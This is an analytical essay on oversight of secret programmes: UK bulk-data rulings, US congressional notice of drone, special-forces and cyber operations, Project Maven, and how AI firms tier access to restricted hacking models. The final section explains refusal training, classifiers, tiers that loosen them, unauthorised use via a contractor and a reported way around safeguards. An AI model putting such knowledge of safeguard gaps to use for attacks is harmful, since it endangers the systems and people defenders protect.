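Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights also requires any government interference with private life to be "in accordance with the law". The tribunal took this to mean that people must be able to foresee in general terms that the interference might happen, and that there must be effective safeguards against abuse. These safeguards could include secret rules, provided the public knew enough about their scope and someone independent supervised the agencies.

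Both kinds of data failed the test before the government acknowledged them. The agencies had detailed internal rules, but nobody outside could have known that the rules or the databases existed. Supervision of the communications data was also inadequate until the second half of 2015. The personal datasets had been adequately supervised since 2010, so their main defect was secrecy, and the tribunal held that they became lawful once the government acknowledged them. It held that the communications data became lawful from November 2015, when the government had also published its rules and strengthened inspection.

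Disclosure mattered even though the databases stayed much the same, because people cannot challenge a power they do not know exists, and Parliament cannot limit it. The ruling's weakness is that it let the government end years of illegality by admitting to the collection. That gives an agency some reason to own up, though perhaps only when exposure is already likely. Privacy International maintained that the collection was still unlawful.

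The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2018) later held that most Section 94 directions from 2001 to 2012 were unlawful because foreign secretaries had handed their power to GCHQ by letting the agency decide what to demand. In *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021), the tribunal held that the scheme had also been incompatible with European Union law.

| | US phone records | UK communications data | UK personal datasets |
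|---|---|---|---|
| First use | October 2001 | March 1998 | About 2006 |
| First outside knowledge | October 2001 (four legislators); 2006 (the press) | By 2004 (a commissioner); November 2015 (the public) | By 2010 (a commissioner); March 2015 (the public) |
| First binding rule | May 2006 (court order) | November 2016 (statute) | November 2016 (statute) |
| First enforced remedy | March 2009 (searches restricted) | None | None |

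The early adopter period for the American phone records lasted about seven and a half years, if Walton's restriction counts as the first effective check. For the British communications data, it lasted more than seventeen years because no commissioner could inspect the whole system until late 2015.

### The agencies' case

The agencies argue that they policed themselves seriously. Hayden told the staff assigned to Stellar Wind that they would do what the president had authorised and "not one photon or electron more". The NSA's inspector general checked samples of the files that justified each target and found no intentional misuse. After the failures of 2009, the agency reviewed the whole phone records system, and it later reported errors as small as an email sent to the wrong colleague. The oversight board saw no evidence of bad faith either. Elsewhere in the NSA, the inspector general confirmed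 a dozen cases of deliberate misuse between 2003 and 2013, some by employees checking up on partners. All this is good evidence that few people abused the data, but it doesn't show whether the NSA should have had the data at all, which its compliance staff were in no position to decide.

Officials also had reasons for acting quickly in 2001. Many feared that more terrorists were already in the country and thought that getting a court order took too long. Hayden said in 2006 that the programme would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers, but the Inspectors General found that it generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Some of the secrecy made the programme less effective, because too few working analysts at the CIA knew enough about it to use it well.

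The British agencies had a stronger case for their data. About 5 per cent of GCHQ's original intelligence reports drew on Section 94 material. In 2015 MI5 made 20,042 applications to use its communications data, whereas the NSA searched its phone records with fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, concluded in August 2016 that the agencies had proved an operational case for collecting both kinds of data in bulk.

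Finally, they say that disclosure did harm. Iain Lobban, then GCHQ's director, told Parliament's intelligence committee in November 2013 that terrorist groups were discussing Snowden's revelations and how to avoid surveillance. The House intelligence committee reported in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and that the damage was severe. These claims are plausible, but outsiders cannot test them because the evidence is classified. They are a stronger argument against the leak as a whole than against telling the public that a phone records programme existed. Britain later acknowledged its databases and published rules for them, and its agencies kept using them.

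### How the two repairs have worked

The USA FREEDOM Act left phone records with the companies. The NSA had to get a court order for each search term and could collect records only within two hops of it. Even so, the agency received more than 500 million records in 2017. In June 2018 it announced that it was deleting everything it had collected under the new system, because companhad sent it records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system the next year, and Congress let the power lapse in March 2020. The oversight board found that the system had cost $100 million and had twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have.

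The Act also addressed the one-sided hearings and the secret law. It requires the government to review the surveillance court's important opinions for publication. When an application raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint an outside lawyer with a security clearance, unless it decides this would be inappropriate. These advocates have sometimes lost. In 2015, for example, a judge let the FBI keep searching the NSA's foreign intelligence data for Americans' names. But in 2018 the court accepted some of their objections to the FBI's rules for such searches, and an appeal panel upheld part of the ruling, so the FBI had to start recording which searches concerned Americans. The prospect of an advocate can also affect what the government requests. In 2017 the court appointed none, but three times it told the government that it was considering one, and the government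 withdrew or changed its request.

Judges rarely hear from an outside advocate when the government wants to watch one person. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Four judges had approved the applications after hearing only from the government.

Britain kept bulk collection and put it under a new statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. An agency must now convince a minister that a warrant for bulk data is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, then reviews the minister's decision and can refuse the warrant. Warrants normally last six months. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and a staff of inspectors, and a panel of scientists advises them on changing technology. In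 2024 Parliament relaxed the procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, after the agencies complained that it slowed their use of public information.

The British system has inspectors and technical advice that the American court lacks, though its judges normally hear no opposing lawyer. Both systems depend on what the agencies tell them. In February 2019 MI5 told the commissioner that it could not be sure it was deleting data when the law required, a problem some of its staff had known about for years. Ministers and judges had approved warrants on the assumption that MI5 was following the rules. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully since late 2014 and that the Home Office had missed signs of the problem.

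## Can reports to Congress keep pace with special operations, drones and cyber operations?

Congress now receives written notice of many secret military operations within 48 hours, a deadline it adopted fifteen years after the first armed drone strike. These notices let legislators ask questions and look for patterns, but they arrive too late to stop an operation, and no committee receives all of them. They also cover operations rather than tools, so when special forces began using AI to analyse drone video in 2017, none of the notification laws required a report on the software.

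### Covert action and military action

A covert action is an operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's part in it. Congress rewrote the rules in 1991, after Reagan administration officials sold arms to Iran without telling the intelligence committees. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security. The intelligence committees must normally receive the finding before the action starts, although in extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the Gang of Eight. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding, and a finding cannot approve an action that has already happened.

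The committees cannot veto a finding. They can object in private, question officials and refuse money for the following year. One finding can cover years of operations, but the president must report significant changes.

The law exempts "traditional" military activities without defining them. The legislators who drafted it said they meant operations under a military commander, connected with current or expected hostilities, in which the United States would acknowledge its overall role. A commander can therefore keep a particular raid secret without a finding. The armed services committees oversee such raids, and until 2013 no statute required the Pentagon to notify them of each one. Lawyers call the military track Title 10 and the intelligence track Title 50, after the parts of the US Code that contain them.

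The same people can work under either set of rules. The Navy SEALs who killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 belonged to the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the military's most secret missions, but they carried out the raid as a covert action under the CIA's director. Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department lawyer, wrote in Lawfare's *Questions About CIA v. DOD Drone Strikes* that Air Force personnel appeared to fire the missiles even in the CIA's drone strikes, and that the president has enormous discretion over which set of rules to use.

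### Two drone programmes

American forces first fired missiles from a drone in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001. In November 2002 a CIA drone killed six people in a car in Yemen, the first known drone strike outside a declared battlefield. Drone strikes later increased quickly. ProPublica counted more than 50 reported strikes in Pakistan in 2009 and about 120 in 2010.

JSOC ran a campaign parallel to the CIA's. Each drew up its own target list, according to MERIP's *Anatomy of the US Targeted Killing Policy* (2012). For strikes in Yemen, the CIA used bases in Saudi Arabia, while JSOC used bases in Ethiopia and Djibouti.

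Congress learned about CIA strikes sooner than JSOC strikes. In December 2011 The Washington Post reported that a classified fax machine in the Senate intelligence committee's offices printed a report within 24 hours of every CIA strike, while the Senate Armed Services Committee could wait days for details of a JSOC strike. Neither committee could compare the two target lists or fully understand the rules behind them. A senior official called the difference inadvertent, and a Senate aide blamed Congress for failing to adapt. *We Request to Inform You That You Inform Us We Killed Another* (2011), an emptywheel blog post that quotes the article, objected that a fax sent after a strike came too late for the committee to influence the strike.

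### What the committees saw

For years the intelligence committees did little with the CIA's reports. A former senior CIA official who left in 2009 told the Los Angeles Times that no committee staff came to watch the videos of drone strikes in his time (*Congress zooms in on drone killings* (2012)). Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, pushed for monthly reviews, which appear to have begun in January 2010, according to the conflict-monitoring group Airwars. Her staff had held 35 of them by February 2013 (WRVO's *Sen. Feinstein Says Intelligence Committee Reviews Drone Attacks* (2013)).

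Staff members watched the footage in a secure room at CIA headquarters and read the intelligence behind the strikes. Sometimes they also saw telephone intercepts and the CIA's assessment of who had died. Officials said in 2012 that the review covered every strike. But in April 2015 the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *CIA's efforts stem scrutiny of strikes* reported that staff saw only selected strikes and a sample of the intelligence, and not the CIA's internal cables about the attacks and their aftermath.

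The reviewers also had trouble judging what they saw. "I can watch video all day long -- I'm not an imagery analyst," one senior staff member said. He could check only whether the CIA's description reasonably matched the pictures. Another said he was not aware of the reviewers ever seeing anything inappropriate. Congressional officials believed the reviews had made the CIA more careful but struggled to name anything it had changed.

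A reviewer who relies on the agency's footage of a strike cannot easily tell whether it shows the whole attack. In June 2012 a missile in Pakistan killed Abu Yahya al-Libi, al-Qaeda's second-in-command. News organisations quoted local officials who said that 15 suspected militants had died, while congressional aides said the video showed that he alone was killed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism then researched the strike locally, and its findings, archived by Airwars, differed sharply from the aides' account.

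In "signature strikes", the CIA chose targets by their pattern of behaviour, often without knowing who they were. Adam Schiff, a member of the House intelligence committee, praised the CIA's "extraordinary care" after watching videos. But he was not convinced that everyone killed in such strikes was a militant, and suggested that some might have been tribesmen paid to help. In June 2012, 26 legislators complained to President Obama that the drone campaigns had virtually no transparency or accountability.

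The early adopter period for the CIA's drones lasted a little over eight years if the monthly reviews count as an effective check. But no public evidence shows that the reviews ended this period if an effective check must lead to consequences.

### The 2013 guidance

In May 2013 President Obama issued guidance for strikes outside war zones. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. Obama also argued that the military, rather than a secret intelligence agency, should be the main user of lethal force against terrorists. The guidance stayed classified until 2016, and President Trump replaced it the following year.

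Moving drone strikes to the military reduced congressional scrutiny of them. Dilanian and Regan (2015), in *With less oversight, activists fear more civilian casualties from drone strikes*, reported that special operations drones were killing a senior militant in Iraq or Syria every two days, but that congressional staff no longer examined each strike. Officials said there were too many strikes to examine, with about 9,000 in the wider bombing campaign, and saw no reason to examine a missile from a drone more closely than a bomb from an aircraft. Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the military had never resisted when his committee wanted to know more.

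That is a fair argument about weapons, but the CIA's strikes had received extra attention because of how the agency chose its targets, who wore no uniforms and lived among civilians. The military was now killing the same kinds of people. There was also a case for preferring the military. Lawfare's *It's Time for a White Paper on Congressional Oversight of Targeted Killings* considered it more likely than the CIA to testify openly and to let legislators tour its drone bases.

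Congress and the White House both made it harder to compare the CIA's drone programme with the Pentagon's. In December 2013 Congress blocked money for transferring the CIA's armed drones to the Pentagon. Soon afterwards the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees held a joint secret hearing on both programmes' strikes, but the White House did not let CIA officials attend, according to a news report quoted in emptywheel's *White House, Congress Arguing Over Which Senate Committee Should Fail in Drone*.

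### Notice within 48 hours

Congress first required notice of individual military killings and captures in December 2013. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 130f*, the original version required "prompt" notice of operations outside major war zones, and Congress added the 48-hour deadline in 2016. The law exempted operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq until December 2021, by which time American troops had left Afghanistan.

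A similar rule for hacking dates from December 2017. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 395*, the Pentagon must report to Congress any cyber operation that carries a medium or high risk and targets a terrorist group or country the United States is not openly fighting. The risks include side effects, political retaliation, unintended detection and the loss of intelligence. A related section requires notice within 48 hours after the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon.

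| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | A presidential finding | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally before the action |
| Sensitive military operation | Killing or capturing particular people, self-defence, defending partners, freeing captives | Armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Medium or high risk, or the defence secretary's choice | Armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
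| Special access programme | The start of a new programme | Armed services and appropriations committees | At least 30 days before |

The cyber rule depends on the Pentagon's own estimate of risk. If planners rate an operation as low risk, the committees may never hear of it and so cannot question the rating. The rule also excludes covert actions, which the government reports to the intelligence committees instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) explains. In August 2018 Congress declared secret military operations in cyberspace to be traditional military activities. This settled years of argument among government lawyers and meant that Cyber Command usually does not need the presidential finding required for covert action.

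None of the 48-hour rules lets a committee approve or stop an operation. Members can demand a briefing, hold a hearing or restrict money in the annual defence bill, and they do use that leverage. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's latest bill would limit officials' travel until they met set objectives.

A notice can also omit the most important facts. In September 2025 the military began killing suspected drug smugglers in boats in the Caribbean, and officials briefed legislators on the strikes. But the armed services committees promised inquiries only after The Washington Post reported in November that a second strike had killed two survivors of the first attack. In December Congress withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until he supplied unedited video of the strikes.

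### Special access programmes

A special access programme is a classified project with stricter limits on who may know about it than ordinary secrecy rules set. The Pentagon uses these programmes for new weapons, among other things, so they give Congress one of its few chances to learn of a capability before anyone uses it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 119*, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees at least 30 days before starting a programme. That gives members time to object, and the appropriations committees can refuse to fund it.

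The defence secretary can waive the detailed reports on a programme's cost, milestones and purpose if they would harm national security. The information then goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee and subcommittee, at most twelve people. Like the legislators who heard about Stellar Wind, they may know of a programme but be unable to discuss it with colleagues. In December 2021 Congress also ended the general requirement for annual reports on special access programmes, though it kept the 30-day rule.

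### Pieces of the same operation

Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues argued in *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* (2021) that the new laws had left only modest gaps in what the executive branch must report about cyber operations. They saw a bigger problem in how Congress divided the information among its committees.

Hathaway and colleagues' main example is an ambush in Niger in October 2017 that killed four American soldiers. Senators from both parties said they had not known what the troops were doing there. Tim Kaine accused the military of hiding the mission's true nature behind a legal authority to train and equip local forces. But the researchers, who interviewed current and former officials, concluded that various committees had received briefings on different parts of the American work in Niger. A former staff member said everything was "notified in pieces" and that nobody was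 in a position to put the pieces together.

This resembles the case of the National Reconnaissance Office's headquarters, except that here the information was split between different committees. More notices would not have helped. The intelligence committees could likewise approve a covert programme without knowing that the military was running a similar one, and secrecy rules would stop members of the two committees from telling each other.

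### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven to bring AI into combat by the end of the year. The military was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. The project's engineers used thousands of hours of old footage to train image-recognition software to draw boxes around people, vehicles and buildings in live video. Another program then placed those objects on a map.

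Special forces were the first to use Project Maven's software. In December 2017, Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* reported that it was helping Special Operations Command's analysts study video from ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed place in the Middle East. The Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, co-written by the command's head, General Richard Clarke, identifies the first users as teams from a naval special warfare group. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project places the first deployment at Baledogle in Somalia. Somalia is the likelier location, because Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of the project, said in 2017 that the software had been trained on video from the Middle East and that the place where it was deployed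 looked different.

The public also heard a flattering account of the software's accuracy. In 2017 the reported accuracy was about 60 per cent after a few days and 80 per cent after just over a week. Clarke later wrote that early accuracy was around 50 per cent and that the software struggled to tell men, women and children apart. His figure is especially credible because his command was promoting the project. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the software's detections were wrong and that the first operators disconnected it. They returned to it with a contractor's help, and during a live raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human analysts had missed.

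There was little outside review before any of this. Congress approved money for Maven about two months after it began, so some members knew it existed. But the memo that launched it described a narrow effort to analyse drone video, and Manson told The Wire China that for several years even internal discussions did not mention "targeting". Officials said in public that Maven had nothing to do with choosing targets. Manson concluded that targeting had been the intention all along.

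Inside the Pentagon, Maven had to pass cybersecurity and other checks, and the team cut corners where it could. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, told staff not to break the law but was less concerned about breaking policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which a 2026 order requires officials to revise, did not cover software that only pointed things out to people. The 48-hour law would have required notice of a raid that used Maven, but the notice would not have had to mention the software.

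Clarke and his co-author wrote that special forces suited the experiment because they were flexible, worked all over the world and were willing to take risks with new tools. Manson gave less flattering reasons: the armed services were resisting the project, a team member knew a commander in Somalia, and a failure there would upset fewer people. These explanations are compatible. It is convenient to try an unreliable tool with a small unit working in secret far from home, but outsiders are unlikely to notice the tool's mistakes there.

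The strongest early opposition to Maven came from Google employees, who protested in 2018 when they learned their company was working on it. Google let its contract end in 2019, but the military kept using the algorithms, which another company maintained. The project's budget is classified, and for years the Pentagon has been able to refuse public records requests about it. Meanwhile, Maven grew from a video tool into a system that helps commanders choose targets. In 2022 a US Army corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 in one day.

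### The commanders' case for speed

Commanders say they cannot wait for outside approval when a target may move within minutes. In Iraq, a special operations task force went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006, because documents and phones from one raid often led straight to the next. Having a committee review those raids in advance would have meant losing the targets, and wider notice would have increased the risk of leaks.

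Delay can also lead to deaths. Cukor had seen American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan die from roadside bombs while the military failed to use information it already had. The Cipher Brief's *Guns Don't Kill People and Neither Do Robots Yet* describes his determination to shorten the time between getting information and acting on it. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team argued that the software would have saved them if Google's withdrawal had not delayed it. Nobody can test that claim, and the software's early record with women and children gives some reason to doubt it.

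The argument for speed is convincing for a single raid but much weaker for a new tool. Project Maven took about eight months to reach the field, which was long enough to tell the armed services committees what the software was for and how often it was wrong. Advance notice also need not slow individual strikes. The covert action law requires a report before a campaign begins, and the CIA still carried out more than two strikes a week in Pakistan in 2010.

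Faster targeting also makes strikes harder to check afterwards. Central Command, which used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff who found the strikes of 2015 too numerous to examine could not review that many one by one. Maven might help, because it tags every piece of data, and supporters told Manson that investigators could use the tags to trace how a commander reached a decision. But the military would have to share those records with Congress, and the committees would need people who could interpret them. The staff who watched the CIA's videos said they could not interpret what they saw.

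## How do AI companies choose the first users of a restricted model?

Project Maven's software went first to special forces, partly because a member of the team knew a commander in Somalia. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose the first users of their best hacking models more formally, with application forms, identity checks and tiers of approved customers. The companies can see what most of these customers do and can cut them off. But outsiders have little say in whom the companies choose, and a rejected organisation can only reapply to the same company.

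### How access tiers work

Defenders and attackers often need the same help. A security team may attack its own server to check that a repair works, and the same code would work against someone else's server. AI companies therefore train their public models to refuse many such requests, and run separate programs called classifiers that screen conversations and block suspicious ones. Members of an access tier face fewer refusals and blocks, or get a model that the public cannot use.

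OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses at three levels of access differ when a user asks for code that exploits a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. For a user with trusted access, the same model writes the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it will not run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer customers can use, will also run the attack against a live website, and in the example it broke into a test server to check that the attack worked. This version mainly differs from GPT-5.5 by refusing less, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much better at hacking.

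Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the procedure in most detail. The programme has had three tiers since October:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Writing attack code, authorised break-ins | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
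| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An application goes through these stages:

1. **Identity.** Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.
2. **Purpose.** Applicants describe their security work. A company's red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must also confirm that someone in authority approves each test in advance. It needs supporting evidence too, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.
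3. **Security.** Organisations attest that they protect their accounts properly. The two higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices.
4. **Decision.** Anthropic decides, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.
5. **Monitoring.** Anthropic normally keeps customers' data so that it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and people review the flags.
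6. **Removal.** Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Every tier forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval relaxes only the safeguards on hacking, so the usual safeguards still apply if a customer asks for dangerous help with biology.

These checks catch impostors better than they catch real security professionals who misuse their access. Anthropic can compare a company's name with a public register, but it cannot easily tell whether a server belongs to the customer who is attacking it. OpenAI similarly wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had permission.

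Monitoring also has exceptions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default data retention period of 30 days, but customers who already had an exemption can keep it. Anthropic is developing a system to run automated checks on data stored by the customer, which would cover some of these cases.

### Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic's staff were the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. They had used it for at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had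 run the faulty line five million times.

Anthropic decided the model was too dangerous for general release and gave it to chosen partners for defensive work. It named eleven: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement did not name them. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that at least two were in the federal government.

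Anthropic's choice of partners is easy to defend, since a flaw in Windows or Linux affects a very large share of the world's computers. Among the partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because any sensible list would have included them. An outside reviewer would still have wanted to ask about the investments, and about how Anthropic picked the organisations it did not name.

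Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave clearer criteria. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations to the project from more than 15 countries, many in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations for which an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

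Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was not among the eleven named partners but had early access. It reported in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier, public Anthropic model had found 22 for a previous release. The two searches may not have been equally thorough, but the difference suggests that the restricted model gave Mozilla an advantage it could not have got from a public one.

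Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group had also been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day it was announced, through one of Anthropic's outside contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating. Its vetting of partners could not have prevented this, because the contractor was a supplier, not a partner.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI took a broader approach. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the checks over time.

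OpenAI did roughly this for the lower levels. Individuals could prove who they were with a photo of a government ID, which an outside firm, Persona, processed. But at the top level, OpenAI chose its users much as Anthropic did, giving its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. That model could also examine finished software for flaws without seeing the source code. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in a separate application form.

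OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defence staff in Washington and began briefing the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

Under equal treatment, an agency cannot get the model simply by citing its official status. But the vetting is meant to screen out impostors and criminals, and a spy agency can prove its identity and employs real security experts. The public descriptions of the process don't mention asking whether a court, legislature or inspector general supervises the applicant. A local water company and a foreign intelligence service could therefore pass the same test, although misuse by the intelligence service would be far more serious and harder to detect.

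OpenAI's rules forbid customers from breaking into other people's systems, which is a large part of what a signals intelligence agency does. To enforce that rule, OpenAI needs to see how customers use the model. It warned in April that it might limit access to its more permissive models where it kept no data, especially when customers reached them through another company's platform.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

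Google was less open about its choices at first. When it gave governments and "trusted partners" its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July 2026, it published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). It explained more in September, when it launched the Fairwind Program with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) listed three groups that would come first: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and large technology platforms.

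Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for access. Google checks an applicant's security history and its "record of ethical operations". Partners may give the model only to their own security teams, must track how employees use it and may not share or resell access. Applicants apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those without one to its Cloud website. This is convenient for Google, which already knows its customers, but it also means that organizations must go through one of Google's sales channels to get early protection.

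Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that only vetted defenders could use it. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026), Google described the first recipients as "a subset of cyber defenders" and gave no date for releasing it to anyone else. So even members of Fairwind did not all get it at once.

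Google soon gave more users access to Carbon. On 10 November it opened the model to developers, businesses and people who paid at least $100 a month for its top subscription (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). It had released the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, in a similar way. Selected defenders got Argon around the start of October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*), and everyone else got it on 13 October. Some early access continued after Carbon's general release or alongside it. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* describes Google's offer of a separate version, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, to Japanese agencies, banks and infrastructure operators.

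### The case for a head start

The three companies make the same basic argument. A model that finds flaws helps whoever uses it first, and defenders have to fix every flaw because attackers need only one. If defenders get the model first, they can repair the worst flaws before attackers find them. Flynn calls this head start an "adaptation window".

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had proposed a general version of this idea in 2025, calling it differential access. Its report *Asymmetry by Design* recommended that developers promote less risky capabilities widely among defenders, vet users of riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions for a few trusted defenders. The programmes of 2026 include all three approaches. OpenAI offered free security scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects, vetted users for Trusted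 Access and, like Anthropic with Mythos Preview, kept its most permissive tools for a small group.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, traces staged releases to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it for disinformation. In 2026 the danger was easier to demonstrate because Anthropic could point to flaws in specific programs, and the software's maintainers could check them.

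There is good evidence that defenders used their head start. Mozilla's count is especially useful because it covers flaws that had been fixed, not just found. Maintainers also patched the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws before Anthropic described them. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but that figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how many had been fixed. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

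Finding flaws faster than people can fix them creates problems. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a partner with a powerful model can send them more reports than they can read. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install it in more danger than before. Axios noted that many government agencies depend on old systems that are difficult to patch. To help, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and later, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, offered $35 million in credits to organisations helping maintainers.

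### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, a little over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities by early May, but cited no test results. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. If Axios was right, OpenAI had needed only weeks. In September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code, and beat Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

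| Restricted model | Announced for chosen users | Public access to the same or a similar model | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Late April (GPT-5.5) | About two weeks, longer for early partners |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About 1 October 2026 | 13 October (Argon) | About two weeks |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November (Carbon) | 13 days |

Two weeks is enough to find many flaws but not to repair them everywhere. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Google argues that its tools can now write and test a repair in minutes. That shortens one step, but a hospital still has to install the repair without disrupting its equipment.

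The figures in the table make the head start look shorter than it was, because the public versions had safeguards that the defenders' versions lacked. The tiers now differ mainly in these safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but the public version blocks or limits risky work. Vetted defenders therefore keep an advantage as long as those restrictions work.

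Nobody knows how long that is. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of that class with safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, partly because of a dispute over a way around those safeguards. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

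Attackers can also do a lot without the best models. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. RUSI also worries that attention to the newest models will distract organisations from basic protection, such as proper login controls and resistance to phishing. Both points weaken the case for relying on tiers alone, but not the case for giving defenders early access, which does the public little harm when it lasts two weeks.

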